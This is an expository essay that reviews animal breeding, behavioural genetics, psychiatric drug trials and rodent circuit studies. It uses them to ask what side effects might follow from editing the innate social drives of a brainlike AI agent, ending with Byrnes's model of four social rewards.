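Unlike these studies of normal human variation, animal breeding can change a single behaviour a great deal. In the most famous case, the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes from fur farms near Novosibirsk, in Siberia, in 1959. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment with him and continued it after his death, described the method in 1999. The experimenters selected for tameness alone. They tested how each young fox reacted to people, and usually let no more than 5% of the males and 20% of the females breed. Within a few decades most of the foxes sought human contact, whimpered for attention and licked their handlers like dogs.

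The experimenters also reported white patches, floppy ears, curly tails and shorter snouts, all common in domestic animals. One proposed explanation involves the neural crest, a group of embryonic cells that produces pigment cells, parts of the face and the adrenal glands, which release stress hormones. If selection for tameness favoured foxes with a weaker neural crest, changes to the coat and skull could follow, which would be pleiotropy by the first route.

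In 2020 Kathryn Lord and colleagues challenged this account. They traced the foxes' ancestors to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where breeders had been selecting foxes since the late nineteenth century. Photographs taken on those farms decades before Belyaev started showed tame foxes and foxes with white patches, so his selection for tameness can't have created these features from nothing.

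Breeding for tameness could still have made these traits more common. Trut counted a white patch on the head in about 12% of the tame foxes and under 1% of ordinary farm foxes. But floppy ears, the best-known example, were rare in both groups, at 0.23% of the tame foxes and 0.17% of the farm foxes. The difference in white patches isn't conclusive either, because when breeders use only a few parents in each generation, a harmless variant carried by one parent can spread by luck.

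A side effect on behaviour is more relevant to AI. Brian Hare and colleagues (2005) hid food and then pointed to it. Fox pups from the tame line followed the gesture as well as dog puppies did, and better than pups from an unselected line, although nobody had bred them for this skill. Perhaps they did better because they were less afraid of people and so paid more attention to human hands. If so, lowering fear in a learning agent could also improve its social abilities, because it would spend more time around people.

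### Do genetic effects add up?

A GWAS measures the average effect of each genetic variant. If a variant raises extraversion by 0.009 standard deviations on average, the standard method assumes that it does so whatever other variants a person carries, and that the effects of different variants add up. Byrnes argues in *Heritability* that this assumption is badly wrong for personality.

Byrnes starts from a gap between two estimates. Studies of twins and other relatives attribute 30–60% of the differences in personality to genes, while common variants in a genome-wide association study (GWAS) explain roughly 10%. For height, he thinks the gap comes mostly from technical limits, such as rare variants that a GWAS misses. For adult personality, he thinks most of it comes from non-additive effects, meaning that a variant's effect depends on the person's other variants.

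Twins provide the main evidence. Identical twins share all their variants, and fraternal twins share about half of the ones that differ between people. If effects simply add up, identical twins should be at most twice as similar as fraternal twins. But suppose an effect requires two particular variants together. The chance that fraternal twins share both is only a half times a half, or a quarter. Write *A* for the share of differences due to additive effects and *I* for the share due to interactions between pairs of variants. If growing up in the same home makes no difference, the correlations between twins are

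identical twins: *A* + *I*

fraternal twins: ½*A* + ¼*I*.

With invented correlations of 0.40 and 0.16, *A* is 0.24 and *I* is 0.16. A GWAS could then find at most 24 of the 40 percentage points, however many people took part.

Real personality data show this pattern. *Personality Genomics* reports that identical twins tend to be more than twice as similar in personality as fraternal twins, which is rare for other traits. It also mentions a rival explanation, that people who fill in questionnaires about twins may exaggerate the differences between fraternal twins and play down those between identical twins. In the invented example, additive effects alone would give fraternal twins a correlation of 0.20, and a little exaggeration could lower it to 0.16.

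Critics of Byrnes's view add that geneticists have looked directly for non-additive effects and found little. For example, a very large GWAS of educational attainment tested for dominance, where two copies of a variant have more or less than twice the effect of one, and found no notable dominance. Byrnes answers that he expects additive effects for education and makes his claim only about personality, mental health and behaviour such as divorce. There is at least one hint of dominance in personality. *Increasing homozygosity is associated with a less open personality* reports that people who inherited matching copies from both parents at more places in their DNA were less open. Purely additive effects would not produce this, although differences in family background might.

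Searches for dominance would also miss most of what Byrnes has in mind. In his model, genes shape underlying characteristics such as the strength of drives, and the nonlinearity comes from how those characteristics affect behaviour, not from two genes interacting inside a cell. One of his examples is that people may dislike an activity because it stimulates them too little or too much. Suppose a trait depends on how far a person is from average, in either direction, on some characteristic that 16,000 variants influence equally. Squaring the sum of their effects gives 16,000 terms that involve a single variant and about 128 million that pair two different variants. A search for dominance can detect only the single-variant terms, which would account for a tiny part of the variation. A search through all the pairs would have to detect far smaller effects at a far stricter statistical threshold.

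Failed searches are therefore weak evidence against Byrnes, but they also mean that his case rests heavily on comparing relatives. One newer method compares pairs of siblings who happen to share different proportions of their variants, such as 40% and 60%. In the *Peer Review File*, Schwaba's team cites this method's estimates of genetic influence, which are 44% for risk-taking and 48% for a question about talking versus listening. These suggest that twin studies were right about the overall influence of genes, but they don't settle the dispute, because the method counts rare variants and at least some interactions together.

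Whether drives act additively affects how far a designer can trust a measured side effect. If they do, the designer can measure each drive's effect once, add the effects to predict any combination of edits, and expect similar results in another agent. The average effects from human genetics would also be a reasonable guide to individuals.

If Byrnes is right, the effect of an edit depends on the agent's other drives. He points out that some people seek company because they want to be loved and others because they want to be feared. Two agents could be equally sociable for these different reasons, and weakening the wish to be feared would make only one of them a loner. If making agents more sensitive to stimulation draws half of them to parties and drives the other half away, the change can be zero on average even though every agent has changed. A designer would therefore have to measure side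 effects on the particular agent being edited, and test edits in combination as well as singly. With 20 innate drives, that means 20 single edits and 190 pairs, plus any larger combinations.

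## What else changes when a drug alters mood, trust or impulse control?

Common genetic variants change personality only slightly. Drugs can change the brain far more, within hours or weeks. Many drugs that affect mood or social behaviour act on neuromodulators such as serotonin and dopamine.

### Why one chemical reaches so many behaviours

The cells that make neuromodulators lie in a few small clusters, mostly in the brainstem. *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, from an Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology textbook, explains that their fibres spread widely through the cortex and other regions. This layout led researchers to suggest that neuromodulators regulate global parameters of brain function.

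A neuromodulator's effect varies from cell to cell. A cell responds only if it has a matching receptor. Dopamine has five main types of receptor and serotonin has at least fourteen, and some of these excite a cell while others quieten it. Comparisons of oxytocin receptors between vole species suggest that the location of the receptors matters too.

The most common antidepressants are selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), which stop cells from reabsorbing the serotonin they have released. They are called selective because they affect serotonin much more than other neuromodulators. But they act wherever cells release serotonin, so their effects aren't limited to one kind of behaviour.

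### Doya's map of four neuromodulators

In 2002 the computational neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed that four neuromodulators each control one quantity in reinforcement learning. The first is the prediction error, δ, which measures how much better or worse things turned out than the agent expected:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(now).

Here *r* is the reward just received, and *V* is the agent's estimate of the reward still to come from a situation. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks future rewards. A reward of 10 that is ten steps away counts as 9.0 if γ is 0.99, but only 3.5 if γ is 0.9. The agent then adds αδ to its old estimate, where α is the learning rate. When it chooses between actions A and B, with estimated values *Q*(A) and *Q*(B), the probability that it picks A is

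1 / (1 + e^(−β(*Q*(A) − *Q*(B)))).

The number β is called the inverse temperature. If it is 0, the agent chooses at random, and if it is very large, the agent almost always takes the action it rates higher.

| Neuromodulator | What it controls, according to Doya | What a higher value would do to the icy-yard robot |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Prediction error, δ | A safe crossing raises the robot's opinion of the ice more. |
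| Serotonin | Discount factor, γ | The robot gives more weight to distant consequences, such as weeks of repairs after a fall. |
| Noradrenaline | Inverse temperature, β | The robot nearly always takes the route it rates higher and rarely tries the other. |
| Acetylcholine | Learning rate, α | A single fall changes the robot's estimate more. |

The dopamine row has the best support. Wolfram Schultz and others had already recorded dopamine cells in monkeys firing in bursts when a reward was better than expected and pausing when an expected reward did not arrive.

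The evidence on serotonin is mixed. In 2014 Yulia Worbe and colleagues lowered volunteers' serotonin with a special diet and found that they more often responded too early in a task that required waiting. A lower discount factor could explain this, but so could weaker self-restraint. *Opponent interactions between serotonin and dopamine* (Daw, Kakade and Dayan, 2002) offered a rival theory in which the two systems oppose each other, with serotonin involved in punishment much as dopamine is in reward.

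Tervo and colleagues (2014) found that noradrenaline input to part of the frontal cortex switched rats between following a strategy and choosing at random. This supports a link between noradrenaline and random choice, but more input made the rats more random, while Doya's map predicts the opposite.

The acetylcholine row is the one with the most evidence that other chemicals also affect the learning rate. Cook, Swart and colleagues (2019), in *Catecholaminergic modulation of meta-learning*, gave 102 people a task in which the odds were sometimes stable and sometimes kept changing. Methylphenidate, which raises dopamine and noradrenaline, increased the difference between people's learning rates in the changeable and stable periods. *Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance* reports that methamphetamine, which acts on the same two chemicals,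 also altered how people adjust their learning rate, and its title indicates that the effect depended on how well they performed without the drug. In the computer model of *Dorsal anterior cingulate-brainstem ensemble as a reinforcement meta-learner*, the noradrenaline system sets the learning rate.

It therefore seems that one neuromodulator can influence several parameters, and that several neuromodulators can influence the same parameter. In the sensitivity matrix, the columns for the brain's chemical settings overlap.

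### Antidepressants and the Big Five

The psychologist Colin DeYoung has proposed a similar map for personality. Among the Big Five traits, agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism tend to go together in a factor he calls Stability, and extraversion and openness tend to go together in one he calls Plasticity. DeYoung suggests that serotonin underlies Stability by helping people restrain disruptive impulses, and that dopamine underlies Plasticity by driving exploration. If he is right, a serotonin drug given to reduce anxiety should also make people kinder and more orderly, with less effect on their sociability or curiosity.

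The best-known trial of an SSRI's effects on personality only partly fits DeYoung's theory. In *Personality change during depression treatment*, Tang and colleagues (2009) randomly assigned 240 adults with moderate to severe depression to the SSRI paroxetine (120), a placebo (60) or cognitive therapy (60). Patients on paroxetine reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism as placebo patients whose depression had improved equally, and 3.5 times as much change in extraversion. Neuroticism fell, as the theory predicts, but extraversion also rose, and DeYoung links the factor that includes extraversion to dopamine.

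The ratios look dramatic partly because the placebo group's personality scores hardly moved. Its neuroticism fell by 0.18 standard deviations and its extraversion rose by 0.08, although its depression improved by 1.2. This suggests that recovery from depression doesn't fully explain the personality changes in patients who took paroxetine. Depressed people may describe themselves as more anxious and withdrawn than they usually are, so recovery alone could change their answers, but the placebo group's answers barely changed. A later analysis, *Specific Pharmacological Effects of Paroxetine Comprise Psychological but Not Somatic Symptoms*, found that paroxetine reduced neuroticism more than a placebo did even after allowing for changes in the psychological symptoms of depression and anxiety.

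Healthy people provide a cleaner test because they have no depression to recover from. In *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits*, Knorr, Vinberg and colleagues (2012) gave 80 healthy relatives of depressed patients either the SSRI escitalopram or a placebo for four weeks. Neuroticism fell by 3 points on the drug and rose by 1 point on the placebo, but chance could easily produce that difference. The trial was too small to settle the question, as its results are compatible with anything from a slight rise to a fall of about 0.4 standard deviations. Agreeableness rose by 2.4 points on the drug and fell by 1.3 on the placebo, but this difference was no longer significant once the team corrected for the number of traits tested.

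*Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment* reports that neuroticism, disagreeableness and impulsivity fell in depressed patients taking escitalopram. The first two changes fit DeYoung's theory, and perhaps the third does too. But openness also rose, and the trial had no placebo group, so it is unclear how much the drug contributed to any of these changes. The genetic studies also found no special role for serotonin or dopamine cells, so DeYoung's theory is better used to choose which side effects to test for than to predict them.

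### A drug that makes people avoid harm

Measuring choices instead of questionnaire answers can show what a drug changes. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* (Siegel and Crockett, 2013) reviews an experiment in which people judged dilemmas such as whether to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others. The SSRI citalopram made them less willing to endorse the harmful act, compared with a placebo and with a drug that acts on noradrenaline. The effect came almost entirely from people who scored high on empathy.

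The same drug also made people less likely to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Refusing punishes the proposer, so a person who dislikes causing harm has a reason to accept an unfair offer. A designer who raised an agent's aversion to harm might also make it less willing to resist unfair treatment.

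Siegel and Crockett proposed that serotonin raises the value people place on what happens to others. If so, an SSRI should make people care more about a stranger's pain than about their own. In Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, the researchers tested the effect on both. Each participant made 172 choices between different amounts of money and different numbers of mildly painful electric shocks. In some trials the shocks were for the participant, and in others for an anonymous stranger. The team fitted the choices with a model that, apart from a correction for people's stronger dislike of losses, was

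value of switching = (1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks.

A person with κ = 0 accepts any number of shocks for a profit, and a person with κ close to 1 gives up a lot of money to avoid a single shock. Each person had one κ for their own pain and another for the stranger's.

Among 89 volunteers, those who took a single dose of citalopram put an average price of 60p on a shock to themselves, compared with 35p on the placebo, and 73p on a shock to the stranger, compared with 44p. They valued the stranger's pain at 13p more than their own on the drug and 9p more on the placebo, a difference well within chance. Citalopram therefore seems to make people more averse to harm in general, although it would have looked as if it made them kinder had the team measured only harm to others. A larger dose relative to body weight strengthened the effect for both kinds of pain, so changing the dose would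 not limit the effect to one of them.

Some of a second group of 86 volunteers took levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine. Levodopa had no clear effect on either price separately, but it removed the premium for the stranger, and people on it gave the stranger about ten more shocks over the whole experiment. This result is weaker (*p* = 0.04). A direct comparison of the two drugs' effects on the premium was inconclusive, so the experiment doesn't establish that dopamine affects the premium and serotonin doesn't.

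Crockett and colleagues ruled out several general explanations. Neither drug changed people's pain thresholds, their dislike of losses or their tendency to act hastily. But people on citalopram didn't speed up as much as usual when one option was clearly better. The team interprets this as more cautious responding, which may be part of the same general change.

### Emotional blunting and weaker responses to reward

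Patients who take SSRIs for a long time often report that both pleasant and unpleasant emotions feel blunted. If the drug weakens responses to all rewards and punishments, a person might become less anxious and less joyful for the same reason. The loss of joy would then be part of how the drug relieves anxiety, and adjusting the dose could not restore joy without also reducing that relief.

In *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*, Langley, Armand and colleagues (2023) looked for such a change in 66 healthy people who took escitalopram or a placebo for about 26 days. In one task, participants had to learn from unreliable feedback which choice was better, and to notice when the better choice changed. The team estimated each group's learning rates for reward and punishment, and its reinforcement sensitivity. Reinforcement sensitivity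 is how strongly past outcomes drive present choices, and it works much like β. If two people have both learned that A is worth 0.5 more than B, one with a sensitivity of 6 picks A 95% of the time, and one with a sensitivity of 3 picks it 82% of the time.

Sensitivity was lower on escitalopram (by 2.8, with a 90% interval from 0.4 to 5.3), while the learning rates were unchanged. In a second task, people on the drug were less likely to repeat a choice after it was rewarded. They also reported more difficulty reaching orgasm, which could be another sign of reduced pleasure, although SSRIs might cause it in other ways. Tests of memory, attention, self-restraint and moral judgement showed no reliable differences. On Doya's map, the serotonin drug changed something close to the parameter assigned to noradrenaline.

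But the result did not recur in *Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram* (Langley, Murray and colleagues, 2025), in which 64 participants from the same trial did a different task in a brain scanner. Sensitivity was the same in both groups. This time the drug seemed to slow learning from punishment, but only by the looser standard of a 90% interval, and people on the drug were just as accurate as the others. Earlier findings also conflict. In one study, a week on an SSRI strengthened learning from punishment and weakened learning from reward. In another, two weeks strengthened both.

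Treatment length may explain some of this disagreement. A single dose of an SSRI can lower serotonin in some brain regions, although the same drug is thought to raise it over several weeks. *Dissociable effects of acute SSRI (escitalopram) on executive, learning and emotional functions* reports that one dose helped people stop an action they had started but impaired their learning from uncertain feedback and their ability to switch rules. Small samples are the other likely reason, because with about 30 people per group and a dozen tasks, a few differences will appear by luck and several real ones will go undetected. Blunting is also hard to reconcile with Tang and colleagues' finding that extraversion rose, because extraverts usually report more pleasure than other people. Weaker responses to all rewards and punishments are therefore a plausible but not yet established cause of blunting.

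### Dopamine drugs and impulse control

Parkinson's disease kills dopamine cells and makes movement slow and stiff. Doctors treat it with levodopa or with dopamine agonists, which imitate dopamine at its receptors. The drugs are meant to improve movement, but some patients develop impulse-control disorders such as compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour.

Many studies compare patients with healthy people, which mixes the effects of the disease with those of the drugs. *Impulse-Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* (Molde, Moussavi and colleagues, 2018) pooled 14 such studies, covering 2,371 patients and 2,168 controls. Comparing patients who take agonists with patients who don't is more useful here. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) did this for 470 patients in Luxembourg and found impulse-control problems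 in 15.4% of those on agonists and 6.9% of the others. Patients were not randomly assigned to take the drugs, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

Other evidence makes a causal effect more likely. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease*, a Spanish study of 613 patients, found that the risk rose with the dose. *The Parkinson’s Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, found that most of the behaviours were more common in people taking agonists than in people who had stopped. About 45% of all its patients reported at least one such behaviour, far more than in Luxembourg. The survey asked about many behaviours, including binge eating and excessive hobbies, whereas Binck's team used a single item from a standard rating scale.

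*The role of dopamine in risk taking* describes these patients as typically industrious, punctual, cautious and uninterested in novelty, yet 1.7–6.1% of them develop pathological gambling, compared with roughly 0.9–2.5% of the general public. Those who start gambling tend to have developed Parkinson's young, to have been more impulsive than other patients, or to have a personal or family history of alcohol or drug abuse. The side effect therefore depends on what the person was like before, as we would expect from Byrnes's view of personality.

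Gambling, shopping and eating share little except reward, so it is more plausible that the drug changes how patients learn about or pursue rewards in general than that it affects each habit separately. In 2004 Michael Frank and colleagues found that Parkinson's patients off their medication learned better from bad outcomes than from good ones, and that medication reversed this. Dopamine cells pause their firing after a disappointment, and a drug that keeps stimulating dopamine receptors may mask the pause. The patient would then learn from wins as usual but little from losses.

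More selective drugs may have narrower effects. According to *Current and emerging drugs for Parkinson's disease*, common agonists such as pramipexole act mainly on the D2 and D3 receptors, and researchers link impulse-control disorders especially to D3 receptors in reward circuits. In *Impulse control and related behavioral disorders (ICRD) in Idiopathic Parkinson's Disease*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) followed patients in Hong Kong and found a lower risk of these disorders with bromocriptine than with pramipexole or ropinirole. Rotigotine probably carried a low risk too.

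A newer drug, tavapadon, acts on the D1 and D5 dopamine receptors and avoids D2 and D3. *Tavapadon in Parkinson's disease* covers trials up to phase 3, the large trials that precede approval. The drug may cause fewer impulse-control disorders than the older agonists, but this is inferred from its chemistry, because nobody has yet compared them over a long period. If it does, dopamine would have at least two partly separable effects, one on movement and one on the pursuit of rewards.

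### Oxytocin, trust and envy

Oxytocin is a hormone that also acts as a neuromodulator. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues tested whether an oxytocin nasal spray increased trust. An investor could send up to 12 units of money to a stranger. The experimenters tripled whatever he sent, and the stranger decided how much to give back. Of 29 men who took oxytocin, 13 sent everything, compared with 6 of 29 on a placebo, and the average amount sent was 17% higher. When a random device replaced the stranger, oxytocin made no difference to how much investors sent, so it did not seem to make them more willing to take risks in general.

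The result became famous well before many researchers had tried to replicate it. In *The Trouble with Oxytocin, Part I*, McCullough (2013) found only five later experiments in which people took oxytocin and played the trust game. *Does Oxytocin Increase Trust in Humans?*, a critical review, concluded that the finding had not replicated well. Carolyn Declerck and colleagues then ran a much larger replication, described in *Oxytocin and Trust*. They registered their main hypothesis in advance and tested 677 men in Germany and Belgium. Oxytocin did not increase trust among men who had briefly met the other player, the condition in which the team most expected it to work. Exploring the data afterwards, the team found a hint of an effect among men who were low in trust and had no contact with the other player.

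Two further studies disagree about this hint. Kroll and colleagues, in *Absence of a meaningful effect of intranasal oxytocin on trusting behavior*, tested 211 people and combined the results with data from 321 of Declerck's participants. Any average effect was too small for most laboratories to study, and it did not depend on how trusting people were to begin with. But Vogt, Bengart and colleagues, in *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust* (2026), specified their prediction in advance, recruited 359 low-trusting men, and found that those on oxytocin sent about 15% more.

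Both results could be right. Only some of Kroll's participants were low in trust, so that study was less likely to detect an effect confined to such people. The players in Vogt and colleagues' experiment were also completely anonymous, like the participants in whom the hint first appeared. The safest reading is that oxytocin has little effect on most people's trust and a modest effect on wary men dealing with strangers. The reason is unclear, but Ernst Fehr, who worked on both the 2005 and 2026 studies, suggests in the University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust* that the hormone may raise people's expectation that others will cooperate, or reduce their fear of being cheated.

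Oxytocin may also have less welcome effects. *Oxytocin and the Biopsychology of Performance in Team Sports* describes a 2009 study in which Simone Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues had 56 people play a game of chance against a fake opponent, once after oxytocin and once after a placebo. Oxytocin increased envy when the opponent won more, and gloating when the participant came out ahead. It didn't change people's general mood or their feelings when both players won the same amount, so it hadn't simply made every emotion stronger. One explanation is that oxytocin makes other people matter more, whether they are friends or rivals.

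For someone who hopes, like Byrnes, to keep compassion and remove schadenfreude, this is a reason for caution about adjusting the hormone more than about separating the drives, because one chemical could strengthen two separate circuits at once.

*Oxytocin, but not vasopressin, decreases willingness to harm others* describes a registered trial in which oxytocin increased guilt and shame about deliberate harm in 180 adults, without changing how arousing they found the scenarios. *Neural and Molecular Contributions to Pathological Jealousy* proposes oxytocin as a treatment for romantic jealousy, partly because it makes people find their own partner's face more attractive.

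All of these findings come from a literature with serious problems. Hasse Walum and colleagues estimated in 2016 that the average study of nasal oxytocin in healthy people had only a 16% chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true. At the usual 5% significance threshold, they will confirm about 16 of the true ideas, but about 45 of the 900 false ones will also pass by chance. If journals publish mainly positive results, nearly three quarters of the published effects will be false. Walum's team estimated that the share was over 80%. It is also unclear how much of the spray reaches the brain. A designer should not rely on the experiment on envy and gloating until a large study has replicated it.

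### What a programmer could do differently

A person who takes an SSRI can't choose which circuits it reaches. Receptor-selective drugs are more targeted, but they still act on every cell they reach that has the receptor. The brain also adjusts to SSRIs. A meta-analysis that Langley and colleagues cite found that serotonin levels drop during the first week of treatment and rise over the next two weeks.

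In a brainlike AI, a programmer could change one signal at one place. If the agent's code computed a separate prediction error for each innate drive, the programmer could halve the error from physical injury and leave the error from social disapproval unchanged. No drug can do this when both signals use the same chemical and the same receptors. The new value would also stay where the programmer set it. Side effects in drug trials are therefore a fair guide to the possible effects of changing a parameter that the whole agent shares, but they probably exaggerate the side effects of changing one drive's signal. The programmer would still have to know which signal belonged to which drive, and whether the drives were separate enough to edit individually.

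## Are the brain's social drives built as separate circuits?

A designer who copies the human social drives can change one drive without changing the others only if that drive has some circuitry of its own. Byrnes locates the innate drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, adopt his division of the brain and describe these regions as hundreds of small circuits, each with its own cell types and job. They compare the circuits to business software for things like tax rules, where every special case needs its own code. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of cells can produce thirst, itching, nausea or even the experience of isolation. In a few human patients, stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus has brought on despair, shame or extreme generosity.

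Many of these circuits only run reflexes such as swallowing, so researchers have to switch a group of cells on and off and watch the animal to learn whether those cells produce a drive.

### Taking apart parental care and loneliness

The usual method is optogenetics. A virus carries the gene for a light-sensitive protein into chosen cells, and light from an implanted fibre then switches those cells on or off. If the fibre points at one of the areas these cells send signals to, the light mainly affects the cells that connect to that area.

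Some cells in the mouse hypothalamus make a molecule called galanin, and destroying them severely impairs parental care in both sexes, according to *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice*. In *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour*, Kohl, Babayan and colleagues (2018) found that these cells form largely separate pools that send signals to different parts of the brain. They switched on three of the pools in virgin males and females, and switched them off in virgin females, with about ten mice in most groups.

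| Where the pool sends its signals | Effect of switching it on | Effect of switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Periaqueductal grey, which helps organise movements | Mice groomed pups more, and virgin males attacked them less. | Females groomed pups less. |
| Ventral tegmental area, which contains dopamine cells | Mice climbed over a barrier to reach pups more often. | Females climbed over it less often. |
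| Medial amygdala, which processes social smells | Males fought other males less, and females sniffed a male intruder less. | The team found no change in how females treated an intruder. |

The grooming pool had no effect on climbing or on how mice treated other adults. The climbing pool had no effect on how they treated pups. Virgin male mice usually kill pups, and when the climbing pool was switched on, they crossed the barrier more often but still attacked the pups on the other side. So in mice, the motivation to reach a pup is separate from gentleness towards it. A designer who strengthened only the motivation to reach others might get an agent that sought more company but was no kinder.

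The separation wasn't perfect, since females with the climbing pool switched off also spent less time in the nest. The separation also depends on targeting particular cells instead of whole regions. *Parenting*, a review of the circuits involved, notes that every brain area known to matter for parental care matters for other behaviour too.

Loneliness similarly involves separate groups of cells. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) kept adult female mice alone for up to five days and then reunited them with their cagemates. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more contact it sought. The team found one group of hypothalamic cells that was active during isolation and another that became active on reunion. Switching on the isolation cells made mice that already had company seek more contact. Mice also avoided the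 chamber where these cells were switched on, so the activity was apparently unpleasant. Switching on the reunion cells made isolated mice seek less contact, and mice liked the chamber where that happened.

The isolation cells send signals to several brain regions. Stimulating their connections to the lateral habenula, a region involved in unpleasant emotions, made mice avoid the chamber without changing how much they ate or socialised. Stimulating their connections to a region that controls appetite made mice eat less but didn't make them avoid the chamber or change their social behaviour. In principle, a designer could therefore keep an agent's need for company and remove some of the distress that comes with it. But the distress may be part of what drives animals to seek company, and stimulating one connection for a few minutes can't show how a mouse would behave if it had never felt lonely.

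Liu and colleagues also compared six strains of mice, which differed greatly in how much contact they sought after isolation. The FVB strain had about as many isolation cells as the less needy C57 strain, but its cells were more active. How much contact a strain sought was unrelated to its known sensitivity to stress. This comes closer than the other experiments to showing a drive whose strength varies independently, like a weight in a reward function, but six strains are too few to rule out a modest link to stress sensitivity.

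The mice mostly detected company by touch. Isolated FVB mice that ran 30 times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth sought less contact afterwards, and soft touch reduced activity in more than 90% of their isolation cells. A designer who copied this drive would also copy its weakness, which is that cloth can partly substitute for company. Strengthening the drive might lead an agent to spend more time with either people or cloth.

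### When the same cells produce mating and fighting

Other social behaviours are harder to separate. In *Scalable control of mounting and attack by Esr1+ neurons* (2014), Lee, Kim and colleagues stimulated cells with an oestrogen receptor in a different part of the mouse hypothalamus. Weak stimulation made males sniff another mouse closely and, if the stimulation continued, often mount it, whatever its sex. Stronger stimulation made them attack. As Medical Xpress' *Researchers discover the seat of sex and violence in the brain* (2014) explains, the level of activity in these cells may determine whether a male mates or fights.

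If the circuit works that way, a designer who turned the signal down to prevent attacks might get unwanted mounting instead. But two kinds of cell may instead be mixed together, with the ones for fighting needing more light to respond. Activating all the cells together can't distinguish between these explanations.

Sex and aggression are more clearly separated in female mice. *Reproductive function and behaviors*, a review of oestrogen receptors in the brain, describes two sets of cells in the same region. Switching off the first set greatly reduced females' sexual receptivity but not their aggression in defence of pups. Switching off the second abolished that aggression but did not affect receptivity. A designer who copied the female circuit would therefore have separate settings for sexual behaviour and aggression, while the male circuit might offer only one setting for both.

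*Ventromedial Nucleus of the Hypothalamus Neurons Under the Magnifying Glass* reports that stimulating oestrogen-sensitive cells in this region made females of one strain attack, while females of another showed sexual behaviour. This fits Byrnes's view that the effect of a drive depends on an individual's other characteristics.

Copying the male circuit without understanding it would also copy the link between mating and fighting, which a programmer who understood the circuit could remove by rewriting it with separate variables for the two.

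### Voles that bond without oxytocin receptors

Prairie voles are small rodents that form lasting pairs. In many experiments on adult voles, drugs that block the oxytocin receptor had disrupted these bonds, so the receptor seemed to control attachment. *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles* (Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) tested this in three lines of voles gene-edited to have no working receptor from conception. After a week with a mate, males and females from all three lines still preferred to huddle with that mate over a stranger. They also looked after their pups. Mothers without the receptor raised fewer pups per litter, and the pups weighed less, probably because oxytocin helps release milk.

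One explanation is that the earlier drugs also acted on something other than the oxytocin receptor. Another is that the developing brain compensated with a substitute, such as the receptor for vasopressin, a closely related hormone that also influences bonding. Berendzen and colleagues found no increase in oxytocin or vasopressin, but this rules out only the simplest kind of compensation.

*Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles* (Sharma, Berendzen and colleagues, 2025) examined the same voles more closely and found that removing the receptor had more effect than it first seemed. Normal females preferred their partner after six hours together, and normal males after five days. Voles without the receptor showed no preference at those points, but they did when tested after a longer time together. Even then, females without the receptor were friendlier than normal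 to unfamiliar males. Faithfulness in voles thus has at least two parts, preferring the partner and rejecting others, and losing the receptor only delayed the preference but weakened the rejection.

Friendship suffered more. The Transmitter's *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders, fortifying their friendships* describes a study in which females without the oxytocin receptor struggled to make friends with other females. When they did, they were no keener to spend time with their friends than with strangers, and they soon lost track of their friends in a group.

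The effect also seems to depend on sex. Long, Hoglen and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*, found that at a first meeting with a possible mate, females without the receptor were less sociable than normal females, while males without it were more sociable than normal males and never struck the female. Sharma and colleagues had seen no difference in females at a first meeting. Long's team had only 8 to 11 voles in each group, so some conflict in the details isn't surprising.

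A designer who removed this receptor and tested only whether agents preferred their partners after a week would have concluded that the receptor did nothing. The voles also illustrate that when a drive is left out before learning begins, the agent has its whole upbringing to develop the same behaviour in another way. The unwanted trait may therefore survive while something nobody tested changes.

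### Byrnes's four social rewards

Nobody has yet found the circuits for human compassion or spite. Byrnes has proposed how they might work by asking what kind of circuit a learning brain would need and checking the answer against everyday experience.

His model begins with an overlap between thoughts about oneself and thoughts about others. Someone who has been hit in the stomach learns to cringe at the thought of it happening again. The thought of another person being hit activates some of the same pattern in the learning system, so it produces a weaker cringe. The innate-drive system can detect this brief, faint version of what the other person feels and respond with a reward or punishment.

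The response depends on whether the brain currently treats the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person is thinking about the agent or about something else. These two distinctions give the four rewards that Byrnes describes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about the agent |
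|---|---|---|
| Friend | **Sympathy Reward:** the friend's pleasure feels good and their suffering feels bad. | **Approval Reward:** it feels good when the friend likes or admires the agent, and bad when they don't. |
| Enemy | **Schadenfreude Reward:** the enemy's suffering feels good and their pleasure feels bad. | **Provocation Reward:** it feels good to upset the enemy, so the agent wants to pick fights. |

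Leaving out most of the detail, we can write the model as

reward = *k* × *s* × *f*.

Here *f* is the feeling the agent detects in the other person, positive if pleasant and negative if unpleasant. The sign *s* is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy, and *k* is the strength of the circuit. If *k* is 1, a friend's suffering of −3 gives the agent a reward of −3, and the same suffering in an enemy gives it +3.

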